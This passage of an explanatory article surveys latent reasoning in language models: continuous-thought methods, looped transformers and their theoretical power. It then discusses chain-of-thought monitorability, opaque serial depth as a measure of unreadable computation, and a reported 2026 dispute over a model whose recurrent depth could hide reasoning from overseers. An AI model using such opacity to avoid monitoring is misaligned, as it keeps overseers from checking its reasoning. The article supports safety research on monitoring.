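| Counting the edits between two strings | 90.7% with 8 loops | 87.5% with 32 steps, 94.8% with 64 |

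The looped models needed far fewer steps, as the theory predicts. But with 64 steps, reasoning in text did slightly better on reachability and clearly better on edits, so these results don't suggest a general limit on reasoning in text.

A loop also involves more arithmetic than a written token. A looped transformer recomputes every position in the text on each loop, whereas a text-reasoning model computes only the newest position and reads the rest from its KV cache. Xu and Sato argue that a loop and a token still take about the same time, because a model writing text spends much of its time fetching data from memory while the processors sit idle. Counting steps is therefore a reasonable way to compare speed, but not the amount of arithmetic.

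### A little more depth

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a looped transformer can solve reachability with only about log n loops, even when the nodes form a single line. It processes every pair of nodes at once. The first loop finds all the pairs connected by a route of at most two arrows. Each later loop joins these routes end to end, doubling the maximum length, so ten loops cover any graph with up to 1,024 nodes. By contrast, a transformer whose chain of thought has a number of tokens proportional to log n stays within TC0, so it presumably can't solve reachability.

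However, joining routes means checking every combination of a start, a midpoint and an end, and the model needs a blank token to hold each result. A graph with n nodes therefore requires n³ extra tokens, which is a billion for 1,000 nodes.

The construction also shows roughly what a fixed number of layers can do in a single pass. It needs 18 layers plus 2 for each doubling of the number of nodes, so 32 layers can handle 128 nodes and 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion. Merrill and Sabharwal call the 80-layer limit "practically unbounded", but the number of blank tokens would become the problem long before a graph reached that size. By the same n³ formula, 128 nodes already require about 2 million blank tokens, and 2.1 billion nodes would require about 10^28.

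They tested a related prediction by training ordinary transformers of 6 to 24 layers on a version of the shell game, with up to 1,024 rearrangements of five objects. The models needed about 4.8 more layers each time the number of rearrangements doubled, compared with 4 in the paper's most efficient construction. Extra width helped much less, since it had to grow exponentially with the number of rearrangements. Training can therefore find solutions close to the theoretical ones, at least on this task.

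More loops help with some problems more than others. Working out the output of a circuit is one of the hardest problems in P, and if it had a fast parallel solution, so would every other problem in P. Most researchers doubt that every problem in P has one. If they are right, a number of loops that grows as a fixed power of log n is not enough for the hardest of these problems, and a latent-reasoning model needs long chains for them too. Vectors save the most steps when a model can work on many parts of a problem at once, and may save few or none when every step depends on the last.

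### Where drawing tokens at random helps

Xu and Sato found an advantage for text on one kind of task. The task is to count how many combinations of true and false values satisfy a rule such as "(A and B) or (C and not D)". Four letters give 16 combinations, but 100 letters give about 10^30, too many to check one by one. Randomised algorithms can estimate the count by testing a well-chosen random sample, and they run in polynomial time for any desired error and chance of failure. No deterministic algorithm is known to give the same guarantee for rules of this form.

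A text-reasoning model can run such an algorithm because the program draws its tokens at random. In Xu and Sato's definition, latent reasoning is deterministic until the model writes part of its answer, so the same input always leads to the same hidden states. They prove that text reasoning can estimate some counts that latent reasoning can't, assuming that randomised algorithms are more powerful for this kind of counting.

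A related experiment trained models to pick valid colourings of a graph at random. The text-reasoning model chose them all almost equally often, while the looped model favoured a smaller set.

This is a weak argument for tokens, because a developer could give a latent-reasoning model random numbers as part of its input. But it shows that picking a token can add something useful to a computation as well as discard detail.

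### From theorems to working models

The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal note about their result on the complexity class P. Li and colleagues got encouraging results when they trained small transformers on problems that probably require many sequential steps, including composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits. Models that wrote out their steps succeeded with only a few layers, while models that didn't needed many layers or failed. But the models had plentiful synthetic training data, and learning from such data is much easier than discovering a useful method on a new problem.

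Most of the proofs also simplify by letting numerical precision grow with the length of the input, whereas real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16. Such a model can't spread its attention evenly over a very long text, because each share eventually becomes too small to store. With fixed precision, Xu and Sato's guarantee for latent reasoning weakens from TC^k to AC^k, a class of circuits without MAJORITY gates. Li and colleagues' result for text already assumes fixed precision, so it still holds.

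Polynomial growth can also require far too many tokens. If the chain of thought grows as the square of the input length, a 1,000-token input needs a million tokens of reasoning. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of how much text a real model can handle at once. In the Turing machine proof, the chain of thought serves as the machine's memory, so a model that runs out of room can't continue without deleting something or storing it elsewhere. A difference in the number of steps could therefore become a practical limit. A problem that takes 10,000 continuous thoughts might be manageable, but at 60 tokens per thought it would take 600,000 tokens, which exceeds this example limit.

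Finally, the theorems require a method that works on every input, including the hardest, but much of what people ask of a model involves no long computation. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* cites a 2025 study that reviewed more than 100 papers and ran new experiments on 14 models. The study found that written reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems, made little difference to questions of common sense and factual knowledge, and sometimes made the answers worse.

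Even on hard search problems, a model rarely has to treat every branch alike. In the graph above, a model that guesses well would write C, F and T and finish in three steps, the same number as the vector method. Following every branch at once therefore helps a model less as its guesses improve.

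## What happens when a model feeds back vectors instead of words?

In theory, a model that feeds back vectors can follow many branches of a search at once. Researchers have built three kinds of model to find out whether trained models do this. The first replaces written words with hidden states, the second blends several words into one input, and the third keeps the word and adds a hidden state to it. All three have outperformed models that reason in text on some tests, but in several cases the vectors did not cause the improvement.

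### Replacing the words

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method, Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". The model reads the question and then a marker that switches it into latent mode. The program then feeds each final hidden state back in as the next input instead of picking a token. After a fixed number of these continuous thoughts, a second marker switches the model back to text, and it writes the answer.

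A model needs training for this, because it has only ever received token vectors as input. Hao and colleagues started with GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and a set of problems with written solutions. They replaced the written steps with vectors one at a time. For a three-step solution, with one vector (v) for each step, the stages are:

```
stage 0    question   step 1   step 2   step 3   answer
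stage 1    question     v      step 2   step 3   answer
stage 2    question     v        v      step 3   answer
stage 3    question     v        v        v      answer
```

At each stage, the model is trained only to predict the remaining text. A vector therefore only has to help with that prediction, not encode the step it replaced, so the model could in principle learn something more useful than the written step. Training is slow because each vector depends on the one before, so the model has to compute them in order.

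Results differed greatly between two of the tests. GSM8K consists of primary-school maths word problems. ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues designed to require search, consists of puzzles about invented creatures. In a simplified example, Tom is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus, and the model must say whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. The real puzzles also include dozens of irrelevant statements.

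| What GPT-2 learned to do | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Write out its steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer directly | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Use continuous thoughts (Coconut) | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Use blank tokens instead, with the same stages | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Use nothing instead, with the same stages | 21.6% | 95.5% |

On ProsQA, Coconut beat text by almost 20 points and generated less than a third as many tokens. But the last two rows show that almost all of the gain came from gradually removing the written steps, and very little from the vectors. A model that went through the same stages with blank tokens in place of the removed steps did about as well, and so did one with nothing in their place.

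The text baseline was also weak. The written solutions in ProsQA contain only the correct route, so the text model was never trained on an example of trying a branch, reaching a dead end and going back. It had to learn to write the right first step immediately, which probably explains why writing out the steps hardly helped. The weakness disappears in a larger model. When *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) repeated the comparison with a model of 1.7 billion parameters, text scored 98.3% and Coconut 100%.

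The GSM8K results are better evidence that the vectors help, because accuracy was ten points higher with them than with blank tokens. Coconut was also faster than reasoning in text, taking 0.09 seconds per problem instead of 0.26, but it was nearly nine points less accurate. Its gain over answering directly shrank from 5.7 points in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 1.4 points in one with 8 billion. Hao and colleagues suggest that larger models are harder to switch to vectors because they have had so much training on language.

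Another possible cause is forgetting. *Why limit the Residual Stream to Layers and not Tokens?* (Farhan, Chaudary and colleagues, ICML 2026) reported that Coconut lost 87% of the information about earlier facts by its sixth pass. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Coconut answered 10.4% exactly right, compared with 11.0% for reasoning in text. Adding a small memory that carried facts from one pass to the next raised Coconut's score by 3.6 points. These results come from single training runs of GPT-2, so the 0.6-point difference between Coconut and text may well be chance.

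### Blending the words

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, avoid training altogether. Their method keeps the model's list of probabilities and uses it to blend the vectors of the candidate tokens:

next input = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + ... + pₙeₙ

Here e is a token's vector in the model's input table and p is the token's probability. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 55% and 45%, layer 1 receives 0.55 times the first token's vector plus 0.45 times the second's, instead of the vector for a single sampled token. In practice, the program blends only the 10 or 15 most likely tokens. After reasoning, the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

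A model can process these blends without extra training because, as *SofT-GRPO* (2025) explains, a weighted average of token vectors always lies in the region between them, which the model can already process. Raw hidden states, however, can lie anywhere. When Zhang and colleagues fed the hidden states of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, back into it, the model solved none of the problems in two tests and kept generating until it hit the length limit. They attribute this to a difference between small and large models. GPT-2 uses the same table to turn tokens into vectors and to turn its final hidden state into token scores, so its outputs already resemble its inputs, whereas large models usually have separate tables for the two steps.

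Even the blends are unfamiliar enough that a model may start repeating itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a stopping rule based on entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + ...)

The entropy is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one token. If the entropy stays below a threshold for a set number of steps, the program ends the reasoning and prompts the model for its answer. Without this rule, QwQ-32B's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, fell from 83.3% to 73.3%.

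The average scores with the rule were:

| Model | Maths, text | Maths, blends | Code, text | Code, blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 83.8% | 86.3% | 85.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.3% | 83.0% | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81.3% | 82.4% | 83.1% | 83.8% |

Correct solutions were also 12% to 22% shorter in mathematics and 16% to 19% shorter in code. Unlike Coconut, Soft Thinking improved capable models on hard tests, but only slightly. Zhang and colleagues tried many combinations of blend size and stopping rule and reported the best ones, which could account for a point or two of the improvement. The largest gain, on the AIME, also rests on very few problems. QwQ-32B solved 25 of the exam's 30 questions (83.3%) with Soft Thinking, compared with 24 when it wrote text and always took the most likely token.

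### Keeping the word and adding a vector

The Full-bandwidth Transformer, the model that Wang and colleagues built to return the whole top-layer state to layer 1, still picks a token and writes it down. Before the next pass, it combines the token's vector e with the previous top-layer state h:

next input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

W_H and W_G are learned tables of numbers. The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so the token controls how much each number from the hidden state is reduced. If the first part is (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and the token's part is (0.9, 0.1, 0.5), the next input is (1.8, −0.1, 0.25). This step adds less than 1% to the arithmetic for each token.

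Feeding back vectors makes training harder, because each input depends on the top layer's output at the previous position. Computing those outputs in order would give up the parallel training that makes transformers practical. Wang and colleagues instead approximate them by running the whole text through the model several times, processing all positions at once in each run. The first run is ordinary. In each later run, every position receives the output that the position before it had in the previous run.

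A model trained with at most two runs became unstable when the feedback continued for longer. When 3% of the training batches used three runs, the model stayed stable through 1,000 rounds of feedback. Wang and colleagues don't know why three runs are enough.

They trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens and report that the models match or approach standard transformers trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. The table shows scores for one model trained on 400 billion tokens and then instruction-tuned, meaning it was trained further to follow requests. The two coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, allow three attempts per problem.

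| Test | Feedback off | Feedback on | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.1% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 49.0% | 46.4% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval | 45.7% | 46.4% | 44.9% | 50.0% |
| MBPP | 40.2% | 41.4% | 40.3% | 41.9% |

The first two columns come from the same weights, so the gain of 0.7 to 3.6 points between them is due to the vector. This is cleaner evidence than the comparison with other models, and it favours the bandwidth argument that a model can do better when more than a token gets back to its first layer.

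The method saves less computing power than data. Because of the extra runs, training this model on 400 billion tokens took as much computation as ordinary training on 600 billion. There was probably still some net saving, since a version trained on 200 billion tokens, using as much computation as ordinary training on 256 billion, came close to the standard 400-billion-token model on all four tests. But the method is most clearly useful to a developer who is short of text rather than computing power.

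If vectors can carry unfinished work, a model should also need to write less. Before instruction tuning, the feedback often shortened the model's reasoning. The effect was weaker after tuning or when the prompt included worked examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that the example solutions weakened it, since ordinary models had written them and they spell out every step. A model that learns to imitate them also learns to write down steps it could have kept in the vector. Training the model on its own solutions might preserve the shorter style, but the researchers leave that to future work.

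Someone with only the finished text can approximately recover the feedback vectors by running the text through the model several times. When Wang and colleagues tried this on four solutions averaging 420 tokens, three runs reproduced the stored keys and values to within about 1.2%, close to the rounding error, and gave the same most likely next token 99.9% of the time. In three runs, a result can travel only two tokens along the feedback path. So although the vectors improve the answers, these models don't seem to use them for a long hidden chain of reasoning alongside the text.

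Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in Attention Latent Feedback. The Full-bandwidth Transformer returns only the top layer's state, and only to the bottom of the stack. In the newer design, every attention or MLP step can also read the previous position's results from its own depth and all depths above it. The model learns how much weight to give each result. In a model with 4.0 billion parameters, average accuracy on 17 tests rose from 45.1% to 47.0%, with about 1.1% more arithmetic per token. The design also improved next-token prediction more than the Full-bandwidth Transformer did at all three model sizes tested.

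In their preliminary experiments, feeding back a single state worked best when it came from below the top layer, from block 7 of 8 in one model and block 8 of 10 in another, though the differences were small. They suggest that the final state is specialised for predicting the next token, which the next position receives anyway. Coconut feeds back the final state.

### Testing whether the vectors matter

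Hao and colleagues believed that Coconut's vectors held several options at once. To check, they switched the model back to text after one or two thoughts and recorded how likely it was to name each creature next. In one puzzle, the model gave "lempus" a 33% probability after the first thought, more than any other option. After the second thought, it gave 87% to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch. Hao and colleagues concluded that the model had kept several branches open and then narrowed them down, much like the parallel search in the superposition theorems.

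For a more direct test, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained Coconut versions of GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models on ProsQA, then deleted the continuous thoughts before the answer. Accuracy fell by one point at most, and GPT-2 stayed at 99.0%. They also read the hidden states with the logit lens. In the text model, the next creature on the route came first and the final answer appeared only at the end, as expected from step-by-step reasoning. In Coconut, the final answer dominated from the start. The model had apparently solved the puzzle in a single pass and then copied the answer from vector to vector. This isn't implausible even for GPT-2, since the shortest route in a ProsQA puzzle has fewer than four steps on average.

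One test of Soft Thinking replaced one blend at a time with the vector of its most likely token, then compared the hidden states that the two inputs produced. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction. The average was 0.996 for QwQ-32B and 0.998 for the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B. In the middle layers, the two inputs also led to almost identical predictions.

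This doesn't prove that the models can't use a blend, because the blends were usually close to a single token. Their average entropy was 0.18 nats in QwQ-32B and 0.10 in the smaller model. The larger figure is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two tokens at 96% and 4%. When the model was less certain, the candidates were often prepositions or punctuation marks, and mixing "(" with "{" doesn't add an alternative line of reasoning.

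Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore also tried stronger blends. They mixed randomly chosen tokens in equal parts and fed the result to Pythia-1B, an open model whose developers saved copies throughout its training. The entropy of the model's predictions dropped sharply in the last layers, however many tokens were in the mix. The entropy stayed high in a copy with random weights, and the drop developed gradually during training. Learning to predict the next token apparently teaches a model to settle on one token. The logit lens can only detect content that resembles tokens, so other information might remain. But if a model has learned to settle on one token by the top layer, we are unlikely to find several lines of thought in that layer's state.

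*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about Soft Thinking. Across several models, the next step depended mainly on the most likely token in the blend. Adding randomness to the blends improved the results.

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested Coconut in larger models by swapping the reasoning between questions. A model received one question from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with the text or vectors it had produced for another question.

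| Model | Text: own reasoning | Text: swapped | Coconut: own vectors | Coconut: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% | 43.4% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 25.3% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.4% | 71.0% |

Swapping the text ruined the answers, while swapping the vectors changed 8% to 23% of individual answers but hardly affected accuracy. The vectors therefore had some effect, but they weren't carrying reasoning that the models needed.

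The test is weaker evidence against latent reasoning than it looks. The models had learned to use continuous thoughts on logic puzzles about invented creatures, but they were tested on general-knowledge questions, where even written reasoning usually helps little. There may have been no useful reasoning for the vectors to carry. The drop for text is also hard to interpret, because a written argument for the answer to a different question can mislead a model that would have answered correctly without reasoning.

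### Silent thoughts in chess

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) used chess, a task where reinforcement learning could improve the vectors. The model, Qwen3-14B, first learned from 12,002 chess positions with written explanations in five sections, covering topics such as king safety and threats. Kshirsagar then replaced some of the sections with continuous thoughts, using two vectors per section. With two sections replaced, 48% of the model's moves were legal. With three, only 19% were, so Kshirsagar trained the two-section version with reinforcement learning. This raised its share of legal moves to 61%, compared with 52% for a version that wrote out all five sections and was also trained with reinforcement learning.

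Kshirsagar replaced the four vectors in several ways to test whether they were responsible. The "before" and "after" columns refer to before and after reinforcement learning. The model scored 58% instead of 61% when Kshirsagar reran it for this comparison.

| What fills the four positions | Legal moves before | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48% | 58% |
| One fixed vector for every board | 48% | 58% |
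| Random vectors of a similar size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

A vector that was the same for every board worked as well as the model's own, so the model's vectors can't have contained any information it needed about the position. Performance collapsed with the zeros, probably because the model had never received such an input. Kshirsagar concludes that the training changed the model's weights in useful ways but didn't teach it to use the vectors as a scratchpad.

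This is convincing for this model, but the model is a poor example of latent reasoning at its best. Three of the five sections were still in words, so the model could do any reasoning it needed there. It also never became good at chess. Its move matched the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, in only 9% to 10% of positions, and no stage of training improved this. The lead over text is uncertain, because a difference of nine moves in 100 positions could be luck.

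### A limit of the idea or of the training?

In all of these negative results, the model had first learned to reason in text. Hao told Quanta Magazine that Coconut would probably have done better at mathematics if it had learned latent reasoning from the beginning. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this with small models trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA. In these models, the logit lens did show several options at once, with the correct next creature getting the most probability and its neighbours keeping a substantial share. Removing the vectors also reduced accuracy sharply, from 94.5% to 13.8% in a two-layer model.

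That drop probably exaggerates how much reasoning the vectors contained. These models had learned to name the creature one step away after one thought, two steps away after two, and so on. With no thoughts, a model may have been naming a creature at the wrong distance. The evidence from the logit lens doesn't have this problem. It suggests that training can produce the parallel search that the theorems describe, at least in a tiny model on the right task.

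In the same experiments, the width of the vectors mattered more than the number of layers. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with 2 layers and 768 numbers per vector scored 96.0%, while one with 12 layers and 320 numbers per vector scored 72.4%. This fits the theory, in which a vector must be wide enough to keep the options distinct.

Better training can also help models that already know how to write. Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *MUX*, give every vector a definite target instead of leaving the model to discover what to put there. They divide a written solution into short spans and train each vector to represent one span. The target is a weighted mixture of the span's tokens, in which each position counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. For the span "3+3=6", the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656. After rescaling so that they add up to one,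 the target is:

| Token | 3 | + | = | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.442 | 0.220 | 0.178 | 0.160 |

The 3 appears in the first and third positions, so its share is (1 + 0.81) / 4.095 = 0.442. No other set of positions gives the same total, so the mixture determines the original order. With equal weights, the mixture would show only how often each token occurred. The mixtures serve only as training targets. When the model solves a problem, it feeds back its hidden states, as Coconut does.

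MUX matched or beat the other latent methods in all 32 comparisons that Suleymanzade and colleagues ran. It used six vectors per problem in 24 comparisons and 24 vectors per problem in the other eight. Its results against text were mixed. The table below gives scores with six vectors. SVAMP is a second set of maths word problems, which the models hadn't trained on.

| Model | GSM8K, text | GSM8K, MUX | SVAMP, text | SVAMP, MUX |
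|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44.1% | 48.1% | 41.8% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.6% | 56.7% | 66.7% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.5% | 65.0% | 71.0% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | 68.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |

MUX also did better on two tasks that require search. In one, the model must put a plus or minus sign in front of each number in a list to get the smallest total that isn't negative. MUX scored 99.6%, Coconut 92.8% and text 84.6%. In the other, the model must decide whether a row of five cards can make 24. MUX scored 88.7% and text 84.3%.

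These results make it hard to attribute Coconut's failures to vectors as such. When Suleymanzade and colleagues removed the targets but kept the vectors, accuracy dropped from 48.2% to 32.7%. The vectors can carry reasoning if the model is trained to use them for it.

But the text in these comparisons was very short. On the main version of GSM8K, the text models wrote about 14 tokens of reasoning per problem. In the Soft Thinking experiments, QwQ-32B wrote about 1,500 tokens of ordinary text per problem and solved 96.7%. It is a larger model with much more training, so length isn't the only difference, but its score shows how well a model can reason in text when it is free to write more. MUX has shown that six vectors can compete with a line of arithmetic. That is a gain in bandwidth, but it isn't evidence of thoughts beyond human concepts, since the targets are human-readable steps.

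MUX and Coconut also depend on written solutions for training. When Hao and colleagues skipped the training stages and trained GPT-2 to produce useful vectors from questions and answers alone, it scored 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly worse than the model that answered directly. A system meant to surpass human reasoning would need some other way to learn.

Reinforcement learning trains a model that reasons in text by making the tokens in successful attempts more likely. A continuous thought has no probability to raise, because the model computes it deterministically. Kshirsagar cites an earlier attempt to train a Coconut-style model with reinforcement learning, which brought no improvement. *SofT-GRPO* avoids this problem by adding randomness to the blended token vectors the model feeds back, and reports better results than the same kind of training with ordinary tokens. The Full-bandwidth Transformer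 does pick tokens, but their probabilities depend on earlier hidden states, so recalculating them exactly after the weights change requires replaying the whole solution in order. Wang and colleagues propose shortcuts but haven't tried them in reinforcement learning.

The largest model in these experiments had 70 billion parameters, and it used Soft Thinking without being trained to. The largest model trained to use continuous thoughts was the 14-billion-parameter chess player, and the largest tested on mathematics had 8 billion. Feedback during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, was tested in models of up to 4.0 billion parameters. None of these projects fed vectors back into a large model throughout pretraining and then used reinforcement learning to make it reason at length, which is the case that matters most for the bandwidth argument.

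## What happens when a model computes longer before each token?

A looped transformer runs its layers several times before each token, so it can compute more between written words without passing vectors from one position to the next. Researchers proposed this technique, also called recurrent depth, in 2018 under the name Universal Transformer. In September 2026, a report that OpenAI had used it in GPT-6 Astra started a public dispute about how readable AI reasoning needs to stay.

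### The same layers, several times

Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice before it computes probabilities for the next token. According to a September 2026 article by Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, the hidden states return to the first layer after the first pass and go through all 22 layers again, so the model does the work of 44 layers with the weights of 22.

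This saves the memory that the weights of another 22 layers would take up, but it doesn't save arithmetic, since running a layer twice takes as much computation as running two different layers once. It doesn't shrink the KV cache either. A layer receives different hidden states in each round, so the model stores separate keys and values for each. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one set between the rounds, which halved the cache but made the model worse. They also tried a third round, and decided that the small improvement didn't justify slower and less stable training.

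Other looped models go much deeper:

| Model | Layers with their own weights | How the model runs them | Layers run per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | All of them twice | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, from ByteDance | 48 | All of them four times | 192 |
| A 3.5-billion-parameter model by Geiping and colleagues (2025) | 8 | The middle four repeatedly, the others once | 36 with 8 loops, 260 with 64 |

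Geiping and colleagues randomly varied the number of loops during training so that whoever runs the model can choose how many it uses. The middle layers receive the output of the two opening layers again at the start of every loop, which keeps the original input available no matter how many loops run. The program can also stop looping early on any token, once two successive loops give nearly the same probabilities for the next token.

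The model's score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a description of an everyday event, largely levelled off after about eight loops. But its scores on maths word problems and programming tasks kept improving with more loops.

Raschka describes a 2025 study that may explain the difference, because it measured memory and reasoning separately. Looping improved a model's answers to multi-step maths problems but hardly changed how much information it could store, whereas adding new weights increased storage. This makes sense, since a model stores facts in its weights, and looping adds no weights but gives the model more time to work with what it knows.

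### How much looping saves

A looped model does more arithmetic per token than an ordinary model of the same size, so it could perform better for that reason alone. *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and two other organisations, removes this advantage. Its models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The looped version runs the middle half of its layers twice. To offset the extra arithmetic, the researchers made the hidden states narrower, then added experts to restore the number of weights. They also adjusted the attention heads to keep the KV cache about the same size.

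They trained models of four sizes, with up to 54 billion parameters, not counting the token tables, and fitted a curve to the results for each design. According to these curves, the looped design needs 6.8% to 18.0% less training compute to predict text equally well. The advantage was largest on code, and it grew with the length of the text and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

This result complicates the bandwidth argument. The looped models did better than the ordinary ones despite having narrower vectors, so at this scale extra steps improved performance more than a wider hidden state did.

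However, the gain probably depends on model size. Raschka also discusses Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design that chooses the number of loops separately for each token. The smallest version, with 135 million parameters, did worse than an ordinary transformer. Larger versions did as well as ordinary transformers and often better, especially with small training budgets.

### What still has to pass through a token

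The diagram shows Nanbeige's two rounds at two neighbouring positions. The horizontal arrows in the middle are attention.

```
              position 1                  position 2

output        token 2 --------+           token 3
                 ^            |              ^
round 2       layers 1-22 ----|-------->  layers 1-22
                 ^            |              ^
round 1       layers 1-22 ----|-------->  layers 1-22
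                 ^            |              ^
input         token 1         +-------->  token 2
```

If an ordinary 22-layer model reaches an important result in layer 22, only a token can carry that result to the next position. If Nanbeige reaches the result in layer 22 of round 1, round 2 starts from it. The next position can also read the result through attention at the start of its own round 2 and use all 22 layers to work on it. But if Nanbeige reaches the result in layer 22 of round 2, it has to compress the result into one token, as the ordinary model does.

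Looping therefore adds computation before each token without passing more information to the next position's first layer. No chain of unwritten steps in Nanbeige can be longer than 44 layers, however much text it writes. With continuous thoughts, a 22-layer model that fed its final hidden state back for 1,000 steps could have a chain 22,000 layers long.

People who want to monitor AI systems rely on this limit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal what a model is doing. A transformer has to write down some of its reasoning on hard tasks, and models tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't have to. Looping directly weakens only the first reason, in proportion to the extra depth.

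### Measuring the unwritten steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term *opaque serial depth* for what their step counts for Google's Gemma models, given earlier, measure. This is the length of the longest computation a model can do between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary language model, the readable points are the tokens, so the measure covers a single forward pass.

To define length, they treat the model as a circuit whose gates each combine two numbers or apply a simple function to one. The depth of a function f is then

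Depth(f) = the smallest possible value of (the longest path through C)

where C is any circuit that computes f and isn't unreasonably large. Without the size limit, a circuit could replace a long computation with an enormous table of ready-made answers. Finding the smallest value is usually intractable, so in practice they take one circuit that works and count its longest path, which gives an upper bound.

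One of their examples is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

| Part of the network | What it does | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiplies the input by a weight, then sets negative results to zero | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiplies four numbers by weights, adds them up, then sets negative results to zero | 4 |
| Output | Multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them up | 3 |

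Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add both pairs at once and then add the two sums. The total depth is 9.

The second hidden layer takes in and puts out four numbers, so the network could run that layer again on its own output. Each extra run would add 4 to the depth, making it 13 with two runs and 17 with three. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would only raise the depth from 9 to 11, since adding eight numbers takes one more step than adding four.

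The same count works for a real model. Of the 4,490 steps in Gemma 3 1B, the smallest Gemma model, 4,442 are in its 26 layers, and the other 48 go to looking up the token at the start and computing scores at the end. Looping multiplies only the steps in the layers that the model repeats:

| Version of Gemma 3 1B | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| As released | 4,490 |
| Middle half of the layers run twice, as in *SMELT* | about 6,700 |
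| All layers run twice, as in Nanbeige | 8,932 |
| All layers run four times, as in Ouro | 17,816 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts | about 4.5 million |

The last row assumes that nobody can read the continuous thoughts. By this measure, the looped designs are much closer to ordinary models than to neuralese, although a developer could add enough loops to match neuralese.

Redwood Research points out that the measure also gives the same result for a model that runs 60 layers twice as for one with 120 separate layers. Redwood estimates that if training compute keeps growing at its recent rate of about fivefold a year, the depth of ordinary models will grow by a factor of about 1.22 a year, doubling every three to four years. Running every layer twice would produce the same doubling in a single release.

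Depth limits how long a hidden chain of reasoning can be, but it doesn't show how much a model can achieve within that limit. Redwood's own version of the measure gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, an unusually high score that includes about 12,200 steps spent repeatedly rescaling groups of 16 numbers. This routine has no learned weights and clearly can't contain any scheming. A more worrying error is that depth could understate what a model can do, because a well-trained model may get much more done than a poorly trained one in the same number of steps.

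### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make less of its thinking visible. According to Hashim, the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, who identified the technique as recurrent depth.

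The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, responded with a string of swear words. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who thought the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines.

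Several of the experts Kahn consulted worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, raises a similar concern in it-daily's *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*. He doesn't claim to know whether Astra is much harder to monitor than earlier models, but warns that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence enormously.

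Within hours, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", its leading model of 2023. Pachocki blamed "confused reporting" and wanted to prevent companies from racing towards models that nobody can monitor. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a forum post, said the reply "soothed the worst fears".

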